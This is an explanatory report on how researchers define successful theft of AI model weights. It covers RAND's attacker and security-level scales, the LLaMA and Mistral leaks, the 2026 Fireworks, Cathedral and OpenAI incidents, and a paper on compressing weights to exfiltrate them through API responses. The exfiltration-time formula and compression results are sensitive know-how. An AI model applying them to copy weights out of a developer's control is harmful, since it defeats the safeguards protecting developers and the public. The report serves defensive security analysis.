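# Threat models and success criteria for attacks on AI model weights

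## Model weights and the parts of a threat model

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of them, and together they encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Copying weights costs far less because they are stored as ordinary data. Weights that companies keep private are therefore worth stealing, and security researchers study how criminals, employees, rivals and governments might obtain them.

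These researchers define a successful attack differently. Some require a copy of the whole weight file, while others accept a partial leak, a working imitation trained on the model's answers, or unauthorized use of the model without copying it. The question of whether anyone has stolen a leading AI model therefore has more than one defensible answer.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

RAND wrote in 2024 that there was at least one known case, "and arguably two", of one of the most capable models of its time leaking irreversibly. The two are Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks, that as of December 2025 there were no "confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". The two statements are compatible because RAND was counting leaks,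 while Bengio and colleagues were counting thefts, and they treat theft and leakage as separate ways for private weights to get out.

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and let approved researchers download it. Fortune (2023) reported that government organizations could also get it before it leaked to the message board 4chan. Within days of the announcement, anyone could download the full model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak required no break-in at Meta, because everyone on its approved list already had the files. In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter to Meta's chief executive, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They argued that the release was so weakly protected that Meta should have known the model would spread, and they asked how many researchers the company had approved and what safeguards it had put in place. If they were right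 about the safeguards, "theft" doesn't describe what happened very well. For the public, the outcome was the same as if someone had broken in and stolen the model, because the copies can't be recalled.

The Mistral case began in January 2024, when a model known as "Miqu" appeared online and users started guessing at its origin. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reported. By Mensch's account, it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work with a few customers. The leaked copy was also quantised (each weight was stored with fewer digits to save space) and watermarked (it carried a hidden mark of its origin). RAND's "arguably" makes sense because the case counts if success means that outsiders obtained a strong model its developer had meant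 to restrict, but not if it requires an exact copy of the company's best current weights.

The 2026 statement is also limited to what is "confirmed" and "publicly documented." Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND added that most such intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence about the most capable states, though it is probably better evidence about people who post or sell what they take, because doing so exposes the theft.

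In April 2026, Fortune (2026) described Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, as leaked. Anthropic had limited access to about 40 companies. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. He was worried about the wrong people using the model, which can happen without the weights leaving Anthropic's control.

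The breaches at Fireworks AI in October 2026 come closer to theft. Fireworks trains and runs models for other companies. It found that an intrusion early that month had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Chinese trade journalist 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, described the incomplete models as unfinished model weights. Criminals therefore broke in and reached weights, but "incomplete" could mean fragments of a file or models still in training, and Fireworks' wording leaves open whether the intruders took anything that runs. The models also belonged to Fireworks' customers, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they included a leading laboratory's flagship. As in December 2025, at least one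 leading model has leaked, but there is no public confirmation that an intruder has stolen one.

### Weights, APIs and output probabilities

Larkspur, a fictional company used here as an example, sells a customer-service chatbot to banks. When a bank's customer types a message, Larkspur's server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (about four tokens for every three words of English). It turns the tokens into numbers and combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer. The last layer gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, with higher scores for tokens that fit better as the next piece of the reply.

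The server then converts the scores into the model's output probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose the reply so far is "Your card has been" and only three continuations are possible: "blocked" with a score of 5, "charged" with 3 and "lost" with 1. The three powers are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to 171.2, so the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The server picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation for the next token.

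The weights are useless without the architecture, which specifies the number and size of the model's layers and the order of its calculations. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees need to know it, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights. The weights take up far more space. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion weights, which fill about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, a common format. RAND put the frontier models of 2024 in the terabytes.

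Larkspur's banks never receive that file. They use an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send text to Larkspur's server and get a reply. Some APIs return only the text. Others also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which give more information per query and can help attacks that reconstruct a model from its answers. Bengio and colleagues place the API in the middle of a range of arrangements. The range starts with models that no outsider can use, followed by models available only through a particular app, models behind an API, and models that customers can train further through an API without downloading them. Open-weight models, whose files anyone may download, come after these.

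As long as the model stays behind the API, Larkspur can log every question, filter the replies, close an account or replace the model overnight. These controls all run on Larkspur's machines, so a person who holds the weights can run the model elsewhere without them. According to RAND, that person otherwise needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. At that price, the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

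Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and the effect of that training is in the weights, so it is copied along with them. But anyone who holds the weights can train them further, and Bengio and colleagues list undoing earlier safety training among the things that malicious users do with open-weight models. They consider this risk greater for stolen private weights, because private models are on average more capable and a thief has no reputation or customers to lose. LLaMA is an imperfect example, since by the senators' account Meta had done little to make it refuse in the first place. The senators reported that it would write a note in which a swindler poses as someone's son and asks for money, a request that OpenAI's ChatGPT refused. OpenAI could also change ChatGPT later for every user at once, whereas Meta could not change the copies of LLaMA on other people's computers.

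### The parts of a threat model

Suppose Larkspur's managers ask their security team whether the chatbot is safe from theft. The team cannot answer until it specifies who is attacking and under what conditions. A threat model is a written statement of those conditions.

A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. A rival start-up might want to sell the same service to the same banks at a lower price. An intelligence service might want to study the weights, and a disgruntled engineer might want to embarrass the company by posting them online. The threat model also describes the attacker's access. The rival can open an ordinary customer account, which lets it send questions and read replies. The engineer may be able to open the weight file itself. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else.

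Prior knowledge can matter as much as access. If Larkspur built its chatbot by further training a public open-weight model, and the rival knows which one, the rival only has to recover the changes. If Larkspur trained the model from scratch on private data, the same customer account helps the rival much less. A study that assumes the attacker has the architecture or some of the training data therefore measures an easier problem than one that assumes the attacker has neither, even if both report their results as "theft".

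An attacker's resources include money, staff, skill, computing power, time and the number of questions the attacker can ask. RAND combines several of these into one scale of operational capacity, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the best-resourced operations of the most capable states (OC5). Each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it. A single scale helps a government or company decide how much protection to require, but it loses detail. RAND counts existing access to the organization as part of capacity, so Larkspur's engineer, who has a password and no budget, can fall in the same category as a skilled outside gang. The middle category, OC3, includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. RAND acknowledges the simplification and advises readers to adjust their defenses where a real attacker does not match the category.

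As the defender, Larkspur can cap the number of questions per account, withhold output probabilities and watch for large transfers leaving its network. It can also give its staff an interface for running the weights that does not let them read the file, which RAND considers practical because most everyday work with a model never needs the full weights. The threat model has to state which of these measures are in place and whether anyone is watching for attacks. An attack that needs ten million questions may work against a laboratory copy of the chatbot that answers without limit but fail against a company that closes suspicious accounts after ten thousand.

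The remaining part is the success criterion, the test that decides whether the attack worked. It differs from the attacker's goal because it is set by whoever evaluates the attack, who may be a researcher, a security team or a regulator. An attack can meet either one without the other. Suppose the rival start-up trains an imitation that handles the banks' questions almost as well as Larkspur's model. The rival has what it wanted, but if the Larkspur team's test is whether the weight file left the building, the team will record that the defense held. Now suppose the engineer walks out with the complete file and posts it in a format nobody can run. By the team's test, that attack succeeded completely, even though it embarrassed no one.

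An attack can also meet a success criterion long before anyone has the weights. When RAND's experts rated the feasibility of various attacks, they counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker toward stealing the weights, even if it did not reach them. That rule is reasonable for deciding which attacks to defend against, but the resulting ratings are not estimates of the odds that the model will be stolen.

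Every criterion so far concerns confidentiality, which means keeping the weights from people who should not have them. Security engineers distinguish this from integrity, which means keeping the weights unaltered. An intruder who edits Larkspur's model so that it steers customers toward a fraudulent account has violated its integrity, even if they copied nothing. Restricting use to authorized people is a third goal. A criminal with a password stolen from one of the banks could run the chatbot for months at the bank's expense without copying or altering the weights. RAND confined its study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights, and treated integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate APIs as important problems outside its scope.

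Real intruders do not keep to these divisions. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks has linked its breaches to a wider series of attacks in which criminals hijack companies' access to language models and resell it. 杨 also says the group was after access tokens, the digital keys that let software call a model. If so, the attackers' goal was unauthorized use, and reaching the unfinished weights was incidental. An evaluator whose criterion is exposure of weights would still have to count the breach.

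## Counting a step toward the weights as a successful attack

An outsider who wants a company's weights usually has to take several steps in turn, such as getting into the network, obtaining a login with the right permissions, reaching the machine that stores the weights and moving them out. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* rates techniques for steps like these one at a time, so its only test of success is whether a technique "directly contributes to the attacker's ability to steal model weights".

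RAND gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker run code on a company's device. It counts the attack as a failure if the device is a random one with no useful permissions, and as a success if running the code brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker needs other techniques to reach them. At Larkspur, the fictional chatbot company, the useless device might be the tablet visitors use to sign in, and the useful one might be the laptop of an engineer who installs new versions of the model. The flaw and the attacker's skill could be the same in both cases, so whoever applies the test has to know which of Larkspur's machines lead to the weights.

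This test can give a very different result from counting stolen copies, as side-channel attacks show. These attacks infer data from physical traces of a computer's work, such as its electricity use. RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, because the weights are so large and the channel is so slow. But an encryption key is short, and a stolen key can unlock the weights, so RAND gives the most capable states a 40 to 60 percent chance of success with a side-channel attack. Counting only complete copies that left through the side channel would presumably put the chance near zero.

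### Attackers and defenses

The names of RAND's five categories of operational capacity are only examples of who might be in them. An operation belongs to a category if it is about as capable as the effort described in the table.

| Category | Comparable effort | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
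| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; or an insider with much less skill and money but significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
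| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The same organization can run operations in different categories. The leading states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 for a few top priorities. Experienced hackers who attack companies at random may be running only an OC1 operation. The budgets exclude earlier spending on tools. RAND warns that this matters especially for states, because they reuse their tools, so each later attack costs them much less than the first.

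The five security levels correspond to the OC categories. A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1 operations, and so on up to SL4. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 consists of ordinary modern protections such as multifactor login and access logs. At SL2 the company keeps its weights only on servers and brings in outside reviewers. At SL3 its staff work with the weights through software that makes copying harder, and at SL4 it isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND says its lists of measures are starting points, not a compliance standard.

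### How the experts scored attacks

RAND's list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. Four of the categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorized code, compromising existing credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. The others are attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

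The scores come from consultations with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six more came from government, six from the information security industry, four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier organizations, and two specialized in insider threats. RAND asked them for estimates, showed them tentative scores, invited corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. It also discarded any claim that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a group could not carry out an attack its members had already carried out.

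Each vector has five scores, one for each category of attacker. RAND defines a score of 1 as a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 2 as 20 to 40 percent, 3 as 40 to 60 percent, 4 as 60 to 80 percent and 5 as more than 80 percent. Bribery, for example, has a 4 for OC3. That score is a much narrower measure than a criminal's overall chance of getting the weights by setting out to bribe someone at a leading AI laboratory.

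RAND's estimate is the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 protections, so a laboratory with better defenses should be harder to attack. When a vector consists of beating a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the victim also has that defense.

The score is also meant for the actor in the category who is best at the attack. For example, the OC3 score for getting physical access to sensitive systems may fit an employee with a badge much better than a gang on another continent. The report is inconsistent on this point, because a note under the table of scores refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the category. RAND's instructions to its experts specify the most capable actor, so that is probably the better reading. On that reading, the scores are too high for a typical member of the category.

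The score combines three conditions: the victim must have the weakness, the attacker must be able to exploit it (including carrying out any other attacks that have to come first), and the attacker must be willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. Unwillingness probably explains some of the low scores. Military takeover scores 1 for OC4 and only 2 for OC5, although the states that run operations at these levels have armies that could surely overpower the guards at an office or data center. If reluctance accounts for most of that 2, a war could raise the score without anyone learning a new technique.

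RAND gives amateurs a 40 to 60 percent chance of success with social engineering (tricking employees into helping) against a company at SL1, yet it defines SL1 as a level that can likely thwart amateurs. These assumptions also explain how both can be true. The score would refer to a useful step toward the weights, and "thwart" would refer to stopping the theft. An amateur may well trick an employee into giving up a password and then get no further.

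The experts agreed most about conventional hacking and about the less capable attackers, OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, suppliers, human intelligence and what states can do. RAND singles out side-channel attacks and large stocks of zero-days (software flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about) as especially contentious. The scores are therefore least certain for the attackers who are most likely to obtain the weights. The table doesn't show this uncertainty, because each cell contains a single number.

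Even a later RAND study that also uses a scale from 1 to 5 isn't directly comparable. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how to protect the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They asked experts to judge each attack feasible or not, then combined the answers and converted them to the scale. A 4 therefore reflects how widely the experts thought an attack feasible, not a 60 to 80 percent chance of success.

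### Extraction and distillation

Two of the 38 vectors use a model's answers and need no break-in. In model extraction, the attacker tries to calculate the weights from the answers, which each carry some information about them. In model distillation, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the answers. RAND's appendix groups both methods as ways of deriving a model from many queries.

The experts' opinions of extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". RAND scored it 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5, and gave distillation the same scores except for a 2 at OC3. Most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. RAND also marked both vectors, along with five others, with an asterisk to show that the nature of the attack could change very quickly. The scores are judgments from 2024 and don't measure what attackers can do now.

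RAND's test of success suits extraction better than distillation. An attacker who extracts some of the weights has made direct progress toward the rest. RAND cites researchers who extracted the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models, which are blocks of weights that translate between tokens and numbers, but it leaves open whether a portion of the weights would be of any use to a malicious attacker. Distillation produces an imitation, which brings the attacker no closer to the original weights, however good it is. RAND can include distillation because its study covers mimicry as well as theft. As a result, the distillation scores estimate the chance of obtaining a substitute for the model, while most other scores in the table estimate the chance of completing one step.

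### From a score to a security level

RAND treats an attack as feasible if it scores above 1, and uses this threshold to decide which defenses a company needs. It places each countermeasure in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on the attack that the countermeasure is meant to stop. For instance, distillation first scores above 1 at OC3, and limits on the number of queries per account first appear at SL3.

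If this rule alone decided the levels, a company at SL1 would need defenses against 10 of the vectors. SL2 would add 5, SL3 would add 14, SL4 would add 8, and SL5 would add only military takeover. That makes nine vectors that are infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for more capable attackers, although RAND's text gives eight. But the experts also considered how defenses interact and whether one would still hold if another failed, so the rule doesn't explain every item on the lists.

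The rule works reasonably well for ranking defenses. If criminals have almost no chance of succeeding with a technique, a company worried only about criminals can spend its money elsewhere. But a score of 1 covers any chance of success from zero to 20 percent. A technique that works for one criminal gang in six would count as infeasible for them, and a company at SL3 might do nothing about it.

### Repeated attempts

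Suppose a technique has a 10 percent chance of success against Larkspur, which would earn it a score of 1, and ten gangs try it independently. All ten fail with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. With 20 gangs, that chance rises to 88 percent. In general, if each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. RAND notes that the combined chance is higher if there are many attempts, but its scores and its threshold apply to a single operation.

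The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because attempts against the same company are rarely independent. Part of the 10 percent is the chance that Larkspur has the weakness, which is the same for every gang. If one company in ten has the weakness and any gang can exploit it, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is still 10 percent. If one company in five has it and each gang has an even chance of exploiting it, a single attempt again has a 10 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 20 percent. The same score is compatible with a combined chance of 10, 20 or 65 percent. To choose among these figures, Larkspur would need to know how much of its safety comes from lacking the weakness and how much from the attackers' lack of skill, which RAND's scores don't separate.

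### Why the scores can't be multiplied

Multiplying the scores gives an unreliable estimate of the overall chance of theft, if only because each score covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a gang tricks one of Larkspur's employees, uses the employee's account to gain wider permissions, and then finds a poorly guarded spare copy of the weights. For OC3, RAND scores these three vectors 5, 5 and 3. Using the middle of each range, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 40 percent, but the same scores allow any product between 26 and 60 percent.

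A bigger problem is that multiplication requires conditional probabilities. The second number must be the chance that the gang gains wider permissions after tricking an employee. RAND's score for that step already includes the chance of completing any steps that must come first, so multiplying the two scores counts the first step twice. If tricking an employee is the only way to begin, the chance of completing both steps might be 0.9 instead of 0.81. All three scores also include the gang's willingness to take risks, so multiplying them counts that willingness repeatedly, even though a gang bold enough for the first step is probably bold enough for the others.

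The product could also be too low because a gang that fails to trick anyone can try a different vector, which a chain of three fixed steps ignores. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that real campaigns usually combine several vectors, in sequence or at the same time. RAND says its scores leave out attackers' ability to string vectors together creatively, and that its experts considered this only when they recommended defenses for each level. But the product could instead be too high, because the first step counts as a success if it helps at all, and the gang might get an account that is useful but can't lead to the spare copy. Larkspur may also have better protection than SL1.

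### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic that its AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task with little or no human help, had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems. According to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), which draws on a report by The Washington Post, the agents took less than 12 hours to get in by exploiting flaws in other companies' administration and sales software. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

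Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited information from its IT, sales and human resources systems, but said they had not compromised its model weights, its source code or its users' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, it had cut off the access the same day, and Cathedral was exaggerating the implications for national security. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its program for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

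If success means a copy of the weights, the agents failed. Under RAND's test, the intrusion counts as a success only if it brought the agents closer to the weights, which is harder to judge. The intrusion resembles the vector that RAND calls "services and equipment the organization uses", on which OC3 attackers have a score of 4. Salaries probably wouldn't help much, but Slack messages might if they revealed a password or showed which engineers could open the weights. RAND's appendix includes a case in which a foothold like this was enough. Attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor of the retailer Target and used its access to reach systems that stored customers' data.

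Outsiders can't tell from either company's account whether Anthropic's business systems offered a similar route. Cathedral's access ended the same day, so nobody saw how far the agents could have gone. The intrusion shows that the agents could quickly get into a leading laboratory's business software, but it is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights. People who call it a near miss are assuming a connection between the business software and the weights that neither company has described.

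### The OpenAI arrest

In the other October case, which involved an insider, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 and charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), summarizing the Justice Department's account, reports that staff found a recorder with encrypted contents in an executive conference room on about September 30, roughly two days after someone had installed it. Prosecutors say security cameras recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that officials described the alleged plan as an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology.

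凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reported that the engineer pleaded not guilty in November. Later that month, a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes the defense as saying that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

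Even if the allegations are true, the recorder meets RAND's test only if it captured something that would help a person reach the weights, such as a password or the details of a storage system. General talk about products or research wouldn't be enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that audio surveillance can be no more than one step in a complicated operation to steal weights, because weights consist of billions of numbers that people don't read aloud. But a new training technique may take only a few sentences to explain, so a single recording could reveal all of it. The same device could therefore succeed completely in stealing OpenAI's know-how but fail against its weights. The criminal charge requires less than either kind of success, because it covers attempts as well as completed recordings.

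### AI agents and the categories of attacker

Cathedral's agents broke in within 12 hours, but this doesn't show that a hobbyist could have done the same. RAND measures operations in people, months and dollars, and by time alone the break-in would look like the work of an amateur. But Cathedral is a professional security company, and the 12 hours don't include the work of building and preparing the agents.

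The categories can in principle accommodate AI agents because they compare operations by capability. If one person's agents perform as well as ten professionals working for months, that person is running an OC3 operation. But agents make it harder to guess which category an attacker belongs in. A company that chose SL2 because it expected only lone hackers would need SL3 if the same hackers could rent agents as capable as a gang.

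Agents could also make repeated attempts much cheaper, which could make RAND's threshold for feasibility too high. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once, yet RAND would give the attack a score of 1. That chance would probably be lower if the agents all ran on the same model, since they would tend to overlook the same flaws.

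The OpenAI case points to a different problem, which comes from grouping insiders with gangs in OC3. The FBI says the engineer used his wife's AI chatbot to work out how to plant the recorder (Gioino, 2026, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*). If chatbots can supply the expertise that insiders lack, one employee could carry out attacks that RAND's experts may have scored with a gang in mind. SL3 accounts for this better than the scores do, because RAND included the defenses needed against both groups.

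## Copying the whole set of weights before being detected

RAND's ratings give an attacker credit for each useful step toward the weights. A stricter criterion counts only the last step, getting the complete file out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) starts at the end of RAND's chain of steps, with an attacker who has already broken into a server running the model and can read the unencrypted weights. The attack succeeds if the attacker finishes sending the weights out before the company notices.

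At Larkspur, this attacker would control the machine that answers the banks' customers. Brown and colleagues assume the attacker isn't physically present and so can't leave with a drive. They also assume the company inspects outgoing traffic and limits it to roughly what its customers need. The attacker therefore has to send the weights out in ordinary replies to accounts they control, and the speed of the theft depends on how many extra bits those replies can carry.

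Limits on outbound traffic work against any method of theft over the network. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, an attacker can't have sent out more than that. Anthropic has introduced preliminary limits of this kind and describes the large size of model weights as a security advantage.

### Transfer time and the chance of detection

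Brown and colleagues calculate the length of the theft in days as

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression, so c = 1 means no compression. E is the number of bits the company sends to each user per day, N is the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s is the share of those accounts' traffic that can carry stolen data. The denominator is therefore the number of stolen bits that leave each day. If the company has the same chance p of detecting the attack each day, the attacker goes undetected for all T days with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

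Brown and colleagues choose inputs for a model like GPT-4. They assume 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, so M is 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. They also assume that a user who receives only text gets ten pages a day, so E is 240,000 bits. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users. The remaining inputs are s = 0.1 and p = 0.001.

These accounts can carry 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion stolen bits a day, or 600 megabytes. Copying the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, more than 16 years. The chance of escaping detection for that long is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25 percent. If the attacker can compress the weights to 1/32 of their size, the theft takes 187.5 days and succeeds about 83 percent of the time.

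Images, speech and video give the attacker much more traffic to use. The table applies the formula to the paper's four usage patterns, each of which includes everything in the row above it.

| What the average user receives each day | Uncompressed: time | Uncompressed: success | At 1/32 of the size: time | At 1/32 of the size: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 187.5 days | 83% |
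| Also one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.4 hours | over 99.9% |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | over 99.9% | 7 minutes | over 99.9% |

The paper's headline claim that compression cuts the time needed for the theft from months to days applies to the text-and-images case. With text alone, compression cuts the time from 16 years to six months. With speech or video, compression hardly affects the chance of success, because an attacker can extract even the uncompressed weights within a week. These rows assume that the server holding the weights can send data as fast as the servers that produce the video. Brown and colleagues suggest that a company could separate these servers and limit the traffic between them.

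The result also depends on how much of the file the attacker needs. If half is enough, copying takes half as long, and the chance of success becomes the square root of the old one. For uncompressed weights and text alone, it rises from 0.25 percent to 5 percent. For compressed weights, it rises only from 83 to 91 percent. Brown and colleagues require the whole file because they consider an incomplete copy far less valuable.

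The daily chance of detection, which the paper describes as "highly situational", is mostly a guess. If it were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the compressed text-only theft would succeed 15 percent of the time instead of 83 percent. The number of accounts matters just as much. An attacker with 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000 would need 51 years to send even the compressed file.

Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that their model doesn't account for the risk of detection rising when the attacker is more active. In the formula, sending more data per day shortens the theft without raising the daily risk, so the attacker should always send as much as possible. If the daily risk instead rose in proportion to the amount sent, doubling the speed would halve the number of days but double the risk on each one, leaving the overall chance of success about the same. Compression would still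 help, because the attacker would have less to send in total.

Another simplification is the assumption that detection ends the theft immediately. A real security team has to confirm the alarm and find the machine before it can cut the connection. If that takes d days, the attacker only has to avoid detection for the first T − d days of a T-day theft. A delay of a few days makes little difference to a theft that takes six months. But a team that needs four days to respond can't stop the compressed text-and-images theft, which takes only 3.7 days, even if it detects the theft immediately. For fast thefts, the company should therefore ask whether it can stop the transfer in time, rather than whether it can detect the theft before it finishes.

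All of these probabilities also assume that the attacker already controls the server. If the attacker had a 10 percent chance of gaining that control, the 83 percent chance of success would fall to about 8 percent for the whole operation.

### How far the weights can shrink

Developers compress models to run faster and on cheaper hardware, so the compressed model has to be easy to run. A thief can accept a copy that doesn't work until it is trained further. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller the weights can get under this looser requirement. They replaced groups of weights with entries from a shared table of typical values, rebuilt the model from the table and then retrained it.

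They tried this mainly on Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion weights. They retrained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the 7 trillion used in its original training, and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Random weights retrained the same way scored only 25.6 percent, so nearly all of the recovered model's ability must have come from the compressed weights rather than the retraining.

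The next table combines their scores with the transfer times that the formula gives for the text-only theft at each level of compression.

| Bits per parameter | MMLU score of Qwen2-1.5B | Time for a 1.8-trillion-weight model | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 56.5 | 6,000 days | 0.25% |
| 2.03 | 55.5 | 761 days | 47% |
| 1.15 | 54.9 | 431 days | 65% |
| 0.58 | 48.4 | 218 days | 80% |
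| 0.5 (c = 1/32) | not measured | 187.5 days | 83% |

The assumed compression, c = 1/32, leaves 0.5 bits per parameter, which is smaller than any copy of Qwen2-1.5B that Brown and colleagues scored. At the nearest setting, 0.58 bits, the model lost 8.1 points on MMLU, about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. They acknowledge that 1/32 is extreme and say the model still performs nontrivially at this level, but that is a much weaker result than copying the model. If "copied" means losing no more than two points, the attacker needs 1.15 bits per parameter and the chance of success falls from 83 to 65 percent. With a limit of one point, it falls to 47 percent.

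Even the 1.15-bit copy is worse than its MMLU score suggests. When Brown and colleagues measured how well each model predicts ordinary web text, the original had an average loss of 3.28 and the copy 3.69, so the copy typically assigned about a third less probability to the correct next token. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold compression, and the MMLU score fell by 1.6 points, although the paper describes this setting as 16-fold compression without a loss of performance.

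The results for the larger Qwen2-7B, with 7 billion weights, were weaker. Its score dropped from 70.5 to 65.5 at 3.01 bits per parameter, to 61.2 at 2.26 and to 48.5 at about 1.5. An existing compression method called AQLM scored about the same at 3.01 bits (65.6). Brown and colleagues retrained this model on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the smaller one, so more retraining might have raised its scores. As the results stand, a thief would have done better to steal the smaller model. Qwen2-1.5B at 1.15 bits takes up about a sixth of the space of Qwen2-7B at 1.5 bits, and it scored more than six points higher.

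The paper suggests that larger models may be easier to compress, because their rebuilt weights were numerically closer to the originals. This would make frontier models the most exposed. For Meta's Llama-3-70B, the difference remained small down to 0.1 bits per parameter, a 160-fold compression. But Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to run full evaluations of the compressed Llama models, so they don't know how well a 0.1-bit copy would work. The GPT-4-like model in the formula is 1,200 times the size of Qwen2-1.5B, and applying either result to it is speculation.

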